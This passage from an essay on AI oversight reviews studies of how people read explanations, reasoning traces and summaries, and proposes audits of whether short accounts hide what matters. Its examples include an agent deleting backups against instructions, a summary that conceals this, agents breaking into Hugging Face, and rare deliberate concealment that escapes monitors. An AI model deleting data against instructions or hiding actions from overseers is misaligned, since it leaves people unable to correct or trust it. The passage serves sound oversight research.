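| Dinu and colleagues | Real attributions in place of a placebo | Quality of decisions | Little gain, sometimes worse |

Much of the conflict between these results disappears when their measures are compared. In the music experiment, people with the fullest and most accurate explanations understood the system best and trusted their explanations most. Bussone and colleagues also found more trust, but they called some of it over-reliance because their participants could accept a wrong diagnosis from the system. The two results can both be right because a person can understand a system better and still accept too many of its mistakes.

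Time and attention probably matter too. Participants in the music experiment spent up to two hours on eight songs, with a researcher asking them about each one. Someone pricing flats online works faster, and may study the formula without noticing that a one-bedroom flat has three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people probably missed such mistakes because of information overload. A credit officer with sixty appeals a day is more like the person pricing flats.

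The comparison between models that used two facts and models that used eight shows that simple models are easier to predict than complicated ones. It isn't evidence about truncation, because readers who saw the two facts had seen every fact the simpler model used. Hiding the formula is a better analogy for truncating an account, and people who didn't see the formula caught more of the large mistakes than people who did.

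The placebo result is harder to dismiss as a product of the task. If a sham explanation works nearly as well as a real one, having an explanation may matter more to readers than its content. Neither the music experiment nor the lending experiment had a placebo group, so some of the benefits participants reported may not have come from the content of the explanations.

### What readers make of a full reasoning trace

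A reader with a complete reasoning trace still has to work out which parts of it mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people do this. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 school maths problems. For each of 50 questions, they marked one sentence in a trace as the target and four earlier sentences as candidates. Only one of the candidates, when deleted, made the model write a substantially different target sentence. The 80 participants, all with degrees, had to pick that candidate, and they saw the start of the new target sentence as a hint.

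The 80 participants were right 29% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. The gap is unlikely to be luck with that many people, but it is very small. Nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help, and neither did a scientific background or experience with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

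Deleting one sentence is a narrow test of influence, though, as the paper's own example shows. The question asks how far James runs in total if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence in the model's trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." By this test, the target depends on an earlier sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model starts planning ("So first, maybe I should find ...") instead of restating the length. Most people would probably guess that the target depends on an earlier sentence giving the length of the sprints, but deleting that sentence changes nothing, because the model can still read the figure in the question.

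A reader who picked the sentence containing the figure would have understood the argument's logic but mispredicted the effect of deletion. Deleting one sentence at a time also misses any fact that the trace states twice, as it did with the warranty term in the contract. Even when the target sentence changes, the final answer may stay the same.

The results for the two models fit this objection. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 21% on Qwen-3's, which is reliably below the 25% expected from guessing. Readers of Qwen-3's traces must therefore have consistently preferred the wrong sentences. Choosing sentences that contained facts the model could get elsewhere would produce that pattern.

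Levy and colleagues told participants exactly what they meant by influence, but the participants still could not predict it. Someone who shortens a trace by hand, keeping the sentences that look important, will therefore preserve the argument as a human reader would reconstruct it, which may differ from what steered the model. Du and colleagues found that language models also do badly when asked to rate the importance of steps.

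Many readers of a long trace also shorten it for themselves. Before designing a tool for checking traces, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users, who worked through a trace that contained errors. One looked first at whether the plan was reasonable, another at the main assumptions and results, and a third at places where the model repeated itself. Several said the trace was too long or had no summary, and four could not connect conclusions to the premises behind them. Some checked individual claims in a web browser. A survey of nine people can't show how common these habits are. But an overseer who is given the full trace and reads only the plan and the conclusion has not seen the full account.

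*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared raw traces with interactive diagrams of them. The diagrams divided each trace into phases with one-sentence summaries, and readers could click through to the original text. Each of the 18 participants saw one trace as plain text and one in each of two diagram styles.

| | Plain text | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries of the model's strategy (0–2, median) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
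| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking (median) | 14.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Correct judgements of the model's answer | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 and 17 of 18 |

All but one participant preferred a diagram. One said they can miss valuable insights in a raw trace "because I just give up on reading it". The improvement in the second row is less impressive than it looks because the diagrams displayed the share of checking, so people only had to read it off.

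The last row matters most to an overseer, and it shows no benefit. The questions were easy enough for people to check the answers themselves, so almost everyone was right with or without a diagram. Felder and colleagues have good evidence that a layered account is more pleasant to use and probably easier to summarise. A study would need harder questions to test whether it helps people catch a wrong answer.

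*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about relying on readers' preferences. Its 50 participants judged correct traces and traces with deliberately inserted errors, in different formats. The formats they preferred did not help them find the errors, and simpler chain-of-thought text worked better. With the preferred formats, participants also raised false alarms about correct traces, and some had high trust and little willingness to check.

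### A trace, a summary or just the answer

Comparing a monitor's scores with and without a summary would show how much the summary helps that monitor. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar comparison with people. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave them hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, chosen so that participants could follow an explanation but seldom solve the problem themselves. Each person saw eight of a model's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for each one they judged correctly. One group of 25 saw only the answers, another also saw the full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by a second model. The other two groups saw explanations that a model had written after the answer.

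| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' table, people who saw the full trace accepted many more of the right answers than people who saw no reasoning, but they accepted wrong answers at almost exactly the same rate. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. That conclusion better fits one of the other groups, who read an explanation written afterwards to argue that the answer was correct and accepted 58% of the wrong answers.

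The differences in acceptance rates between a trace and a summary are too small to rely on. Each rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the gap between two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and more once we account for each person making several judgements. A real difference of 10 points in how often people accept wrong answers could easily go undetected.

The same problem appears when we use the formula for monitors to calculate how much of the trace's benefit the summary keeps. Overall, the trace improved people's judgements by 6.6 points and the summary improved them by 2.4, so the summary keeps 36% of the benefit. It keeps 84% among people who said they could not solve the problem, who are most like the administrator, and 31% among people who thought they might solve it with more time. There is no obvious reason for the summary to work so much better for one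 group than the other, and the most likely explanation is chance.

When participants said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they said it had not helped. For summaries, the rates were 77% and 25%. Only half of the answers were right, and people were correct more often when the trace had *not* seemed helpful (67% against 56%). A readable trace may persuade people, or people who already believe an answer may find its reasoning more helpful. In either case, a company that asks overseers whether its summaries are helpful is partly measuring how often they agree with the model.

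Participants also rated the explanation that argued for the answer as helpful 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace. A different model wrote that explanation after the fact, so it did not show how the first model reached its answer. Readers evidently cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation describes the process that produced the answer.

### Noticing that a step is missing

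None of these experiments asked people to find a gap, but Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Critical or Compliant?*. They took 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture and a short text, and had a model reason about whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some traces intact and damaged others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 online workers read one trace with its verdict and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The workers then rated how far they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system with similar judgements.

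| Trace | Said there was an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The 39.4% overstates how many readers noticed the missing step, because 15.5% reported an error even when there was none. If the same share would have complained about any trace, only about 28% of the readers noticed something wrong because of the missing step. The equivalent figure for contradictions is about 63%. A careful reader can find a contradiction in the text itself, but to notice a missing step she needs some idea of what should be there.

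Across all the traces, people also reported errors less often when the wording was confident (40.5% of the time) than when it was hedged (50%), although confident wording did not make them agree more or trust the system more. This adds to the danger of a summariser that drops hedges, because the firmer wording may also make an overseer less likely to look for other problems.

People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read an intact trace. In 27.5% of the cases with a missing step, the reader failed to report a problem and also gave a high rating for agreement or trust, about twice the share for the other kinds of damage. Park and colleagues point out that this link is correlational, so readers who already agreed with the verdict may have checked less carefully.

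Some of the missing steps may have been too obvious to need stating. If a trace describes a man smoking beside a baby and ends with the verdict that this is wrong, few people would count leaving out the premise that smoke harms babies as an error, and it would be reasonable for them not to report it. Also, the steps that the researchers cut from the text were not necessarily what had led the model to its verdict.

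Monitoring models have similar trouble. Park and colleagues gave six models the same task, and the models detected 30–68% of the missing steps and 70–94% of the contradictions. The wording of the question mattered a great deal. Detection of missing steps rose from 31% with a general question about errors to 79% with one that described the possible kinds of error, while false alarms stayed at 20% of intact traces. A question specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to half of the intact traces.

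### Over-reading, missing the gap and deciding worse

The experiments bear on three separate claims, and the evidence for them is far from equal.

There is good evidence that lay readers read too much into partial feature explanations. Xuan and colleagues found this with all four formats they tested. Whether readers treat the account as complete is less certain. In the music experiment, readers assumed that a complete list was partial, so the common problem may be that people cannot tell how much an account covers. There is no comparable evidence about reasoning summaries, because Palod and colleagues asked whether an answer was right but not what the summary had left out.

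The evidence that people fail to notice a particular omission comes from one large experiment, which used moral judgements and artificially damaged text. The problem is probably worse outside the laboratory, because Park and colleagues told their readers to look for errors, and removing a step left a gap in the argument. The summary of the deleted backups has no such gap, since nothing in its four lines suggests that there was ever an instruction to keep the files.

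The evidence is weakest for the claim that matters most, that people make worse decisions because of what an account leaves out. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that this can happen when someone designs the omission to deceive. Palod and colleagues compared traces with summaries, but they had too few participants to detect any but a very large difference and did not control what the summaries omitted. A direct test would use cases in which one known fact ought to change the verdict, include that fact in the account for only half of the overseers, and count how many in each group approve. The result is easy to predict for the deleted backups, but nobody knows how many verdicts would change for an ordinary refusal letter that gives three reasons out of forty.

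## Presenting a partial account and testing whether it is enough

A bank can measure how often seeing the full list of factors would change its officers' verdicts. It should improve the short list first, since some improvements take almost no effort.

### A line for everything left out

The easiest improvement is to include totals for the hidden factors, like the +1.0 and −0.7 in the twelve-feature loan example. An officer can then see that the hidden adverse features lowered the applicant's score by more than the 0.5 by which she missed the pass mark, which is a good reason to ask what they were.

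A reasoning summary has no known total to compare it against, but software can count the commands and files it leaves out. Under the four lines about the deleted backups, the administrator might read: "The agent ran 61 commands and opened 9 files. This summary mentions 4 commands and no files." The program that logs the agent's actions should produce these counts, because a summarising model might get them wrong. Counts like these show how much was left out, but not how important it was. The file count would be nine whether every file was harmless or one contained an instruction to keep the backups.

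Grouping small related factors gives the reader something to ask about. A reader would question "Neighbourhood, −0.7" but not seven separate entries of −0.1. Each group needs two totals, one for the factors that raised the score and one for those that lowered it, because they can offset each other. If the local default rate lowered an applicant's score by 0.6 and local house prices raised it by 0.5, a single entry of −0.1 would hide both effects.

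The obvious way to group the steps of a reasoning trace is by phase of work, as in the diagrams that Felder and colleagues tested. But a phase labelled "checked disk usage and old files" could easily hide the instruction. An overseer looking for misconduct would do better with one heading for all the instructions the agent came across, however briefly it dealt with them.

### Why a disclaimer is not enough

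A designer can also state the limits of an explanation. Sokol and Flach recommend giving readers the conditions under which an explanation holds. The bank might say in its letter that its reasons apply only to this applicant and do not show what would have reversed the decision.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) questions whether such disclaimers are enough. Any explanation leaves out far more than a designer can list, and a long list would overwhelm readers. A disclaimer helps only those who understand it and can apply it. Because it adds no information about the model, readers may also lose interest or trust. The paper proposes adding a second, complementary explanation, chosen to correct what readers are likely to misunderstand in the first.

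That paper had no user test, but a later one did. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, analysed the answers of 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI, to questions about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Some participants saw how much each of six features had contributed to an applicant's score. Others saw curves of how the score would move if one feature changed and the rest stayed put. Within each group, participants got one of three versions:

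- the explanation with a brief note on what it conveys
- the explanation with a chatbot which, when someone asked for something the explanation could not support, said so and gave the reason
- the same chatbot, which then also showed a second explanation that did answer the question

Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that answer.

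| Version | Contributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot states the limits and adds a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Each of the chatbot's warnings answered a question the participant had just asked, so the warnings were better targeted than anything a bank could print. Even so, people who got only the warnings missed half of the gaps in the contributions and about two thirds of those in the curves. They also gave the list of contributions lower ratings for detail than people who had only the note, which is reasonable because the warnings had told them what the list lacked.

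People who saw contributions also scored higher on the questions they could answer, at about 80% with either chatbot compared with 67.6% with the note, so the earlier improvement did not come simply from answering "cannot tell" to everything.

### A second explanation that fills the gap

Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people before the online study, and the interviews suggest that a second explanation does little by itself. Participants who saw three explanations on one dashboard tended to pick a favourite and use it for every question. One participant had ranked the features by the shape of their curves, although the curves do not support such a ranking. When the list of contributions seemed to agree, the participant took this as confirmation that the method worked. Misreadings also often persisted when a chatbot fetched the right explanation without saying what was wrong with the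 first one.

The online study had no version that gave a second explanation without a warning, so the evidence that people need both comes partly from those nine interviews. Practice may also account for some of the first jump in the table, because people with a chatbot had to ask it at least ten questions and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for everyone else. Practice can't account for much of the second jump, because the two chatbot groups spent almost the same amount of time. The study did not test whether people who noticed the limits then made better decisions.

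To choose the second explanation, the 2025 paper suggests looking for one that adds something new, repeats little, and still shares enough with the first for readers to connect the two. It expresses the gain from adding explanation Y to explanation X as

information gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y and I(X; Y) is the amount that X already gave. The paper offers only rough stand-ins for these quantities, such as the length of an explanation, so the formula is more useful as a reminder than as a calculation.

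A list of contributions and a counterfactual are useful together. In the paper's example, cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, but the smallest change that would lower the prediction is to reduce blood pressure and exercise more. A patient who saw only the list might work on cholesterol alone, and one who saw only the counterfactual might conclude that cholesterol hardly mattered.

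The most useful addition for the refused loan applicant would be a sentence saying that, with the same finances in an average neighbourhood, she would have scored +0.2 and got the loan. For the administrator, it would be a list, taken from the log, of the files the agent opened.

Overseers' questions are a good guide to what to add to an explanation. By an automated count, 77.5% of participants' questions to the two chatbots could not be answered from the explanation on their screen. If a bank recorded what its officers ask about the letters, it would soon learn which missing information to add first.

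### Leaving the detail a click away

Designers often keep the first view short and put the rest behind a link. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) tested a program that estimated the mood of people's writing. One version showed a single gauge, and the other also coloured each word by its effect on the estimate. The 100 people who tried both expected the coloured version to perform better but changed their minds after using it, apparently because the colours distracted them and disrupted their simple ideas of how the program worked. Springer and Whittaker suggest showing simplified feedback first and the rest later, partly because simplified feedback hides possible errors. That may suit someone trying out a mood tracker, but it doesn't suit an overseer, whose job is to find those errors.

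The larger problem is that people seldom open the detail. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, 2020) logged a month of visits to the English edition and found about one click on a reference for every 300 page views. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults and found that they clicked a source inside a Google AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Checking was more common in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which people put their own questions to a chatbot. They checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%, and more than half of the participants never checked any.

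A credit officer whose job is to review decisions would probably open more links than a casual reader does. But Ding and colleagues also found that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the citations were random pages unrelated to the question. A link to the full account may therefore reassure overseers who never open it.

People mostly look further when something surprises them. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician expected to click for an explanation only if the AI's risk rating conflicted with their own. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), some students never opened the explanations in a tutoring program because they found its hints clear enough. Checking only when surprised is a sensible way to save time, but it fails in the deleted-backups case, where the summary is clear and describes what the administrator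 would expect.

Asking users which layout they prefer isn't enough to determine how much to show. In an exploratory test in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, seven of 11 participants preferred a thorough explanation with a link to the evidence, and two preferred a brief alert with a link, but the test didn't measure which version led to better decisions. Acceptance rates are also a poor guide to how much to show. *Less or More* (2025) found that people using very small screens accepted more recommendations when a structured explanation was always displayed than when it appeared adaptively, although they understood the reasoning about equally well.

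A better design shows the hidden detail automatically when it could matter. The bank could show the full list whenever the hidden features in the applicant's favour, or those against, add up to more than the applicant's distance from the pass mark. The applicant who missed by 0.5 with −0.7 hidden would trigger this rule, and one who missed by forty points with six hidden would not. For an agent, the trigger could be any deletion, payment or change of permissions, or any instruction it read and did not follow. Like a disclaimer, such a rule covers only the dangers its designer thought of.

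### Full traces for a few reviewers

The risks of copying and dangerous content are reasons to withhold reasoning traces from the public, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold them from a small group bound by agreed terms. A company can give users a summary, give overseers the summary and the action log, and let a monitoring model read everything. Davies and Bearman propose a further level of access for qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the developer. They would get the raw traces and enough detail about the model's architecture to check whether it still needs to write its reasoning down.

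METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received raw traces from the developers in its pilot assessment of frontier risks in early 2026. Google DeepMind has said it may grant access to raw traces where proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share architectural information highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned that such information could easily leak.

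Davies and Bearman started from 21 possible disclosures and chose five that they judged both informative and feasible:

| Disclosure | What the developer would provide |
|---|---|
| Access | Raw traces and relevant architectural details for qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | An average score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the traces |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests, each aimed at a different way a trace can mislead |
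| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the trace than with actions alone |

One faithfulness test is to reword a trace while keeping its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording must have carried something that an ordinary reader would not see.

Each of the five has been reported by at least one developer, but no developer reports them all. The first matters most because outsiders can't check the other four without the traces. Uplift comes closest to a verdict-change rate, but it uses a monitor instead of a human overseer.

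An overseer with access to the full reasoning can still miss a problem. In a report on one case of misconduct by its agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original. A reviewer who relies on such a translation is reading another partial account. Access also doesn't help if the monitor is off. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said that its monitoring of reasoning traces would probably have caught them if it had been running. An outside evaluator who studies a few thousand traces can check a developer's general claims but will almost certainly never see the administrator's case.

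### An audit of verdicts

At the prices assumed earlier, the full account is worth reading if it would change more than 0.5% of verdicts. To estimate the rate, an organisation can run an audit in four steps:

1. Fix the number of cases in advance and draw them at random from those that overseers handle.
2. Give an overseer the short account, with no more time than she would normally have, and record her verdict.
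3. Show her the full account of the same case and record her verdict again.
4. Have someone else judge whether each change was a correction or a new mistake, if possible from evidence outside both accounts.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) used a similar before-and-after design, with an AI's advice in place of the full account. The 283 participants predicted which university students would drop out. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the participant switched 42.9% of the time. In 0.68% of cases, participants switched even though the AI had agreed with them.

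That second figure is already above the bank's threshold of 0.5%. Credit officers may change their minds less often than people doing quick online tasks, but some will still do so for no good reason. The bank should therefore include control cases in which officers see the short account twice, and subtract the share of decisions that change in those cases from the share that change in the others. The sample sizes below do not include this correction, which would make them larger.

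Suppose the audit covers 300 cases and no verdict changes. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit on the true rate, which could thus be as high as about 1%, twice the threshold. Even if the true rate were exactly 0.5%, 22% of such audits would find no changes, so the bank can't conclude that its letter is good enough.

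Now suppose that another audit finds six changes in 200 cases, a rate of 3%. A standard formula for the 95% interval, due to Wilson, is

[ r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where *r* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96. It gives a range from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The low end is nearly three times the threshold, so this short account fails unless many of the changes were mistakes. If five were corrections and one was a mistake, the net gain is four verdicts in 200, or 2%. At 2,000 pounds a verdict that is worth 40 pounds a case, compared with 10 pounds for the reading.

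Neither sample was large enough for any short account to pass. With no changes at all, 200 cases would still leave an upper bound of 1.5%. To get the bound below 0.5%, the bank would need these numbers:

| Verdicts changed | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 600 |
| 1 | about 950 |
| 2 | about 1,260 |

Planning for 600 cases is risky because a single change means failure. A short account with a true change rate of only 0.1% would fail that audit 45% of the time. If the bank plans for 1,260 cases and allows up to two changes, the same account would pass 87% of the time. The extra reading costs 12,600 pounds, about as much as six wrong verdicts. The bank must choose the number of cases beforehand, since an auditor who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually pass some accounts that should fail. It should also spread the cases over many officers so that one careless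 officer can't decide the outcome.

### What the audit misses

If the full account also omits the real cause of a decision, reading it won't change reviewers' judgments, and the short account will pass the test. Testers can catch this by adding cases with a planted cause. The company might put an instruction to keep the backups into 40 test folders, let the agent work on them, and pick out the runs in which it deleted the files anyway. Suppose there are 20 such runs, and reviewers with the full trace object to the deletion in only five. The trace then omits the instruction or makes it hard to find in three-quarters of those runs, so unchanged judgments in ordinary cases are weak evidence that the short account is enough. A bank could do the same with a copy of its model deliberately trained to rely on postcode.

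Planted cases also show whether reviewers read the full account. In one of their explanations, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The researchers later thought they had hidden it too well. It also appeared in an easy case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and much of a bank's audit would consist of such cases.

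Anchoring is another problem, because a reviewer who has committed to a verdict may defend it. Participants in the dropout study were less likely to switch the longer they had spent on their first choice. When that choice was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they switched only 48% of the time. Some of this reluctance may be distrust of the AI, but an audit that asks the same reviewer twice will probably count too few changes of verdict.

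Using separate reviewers avoids this, with one group seeing only the short account and the other only the full one. But reviewers sometimes disagree even when they read the same account. Suppose two officers who read the same letter reach different verdicts in 10% of cases. To have a good chance of detecting a rise to 10.5% when one of them reads the full list instead, the bank would need nearly 58,000 pairs of verdicts in which both officers read the letter, and as many in which one reads the full list. Separate reviewers are therefore much more practical for the planted cases, where the full account ought to make a large difference. If 80% of those with the summary approve a deletion and only 40% of those with the trace do, a few dozen verdicts in each group will show the difference.

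A random sample of any practical size will usually miss rare, deliberate concealment. If an agent hides something serious in one task in 10,000, a random audit of 1,260 tasks has a 12% chance of including at least one example. Auditors need a second sample chosen for risk, made up of tasks with irreversible actions, tasks whose summary and log disagree, and tasks flagged by a monitoring model that reads every trace. They should report this sample separately, because its rate of change can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary cases.

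The company can also ask a team to write summaries that hide a known fact without stating anything false. It can then mix these with ordinary summaries and count how many of the misleading ones the overseers catch. Whoever supplies the real summaries should not know which cases the auditors will pick.
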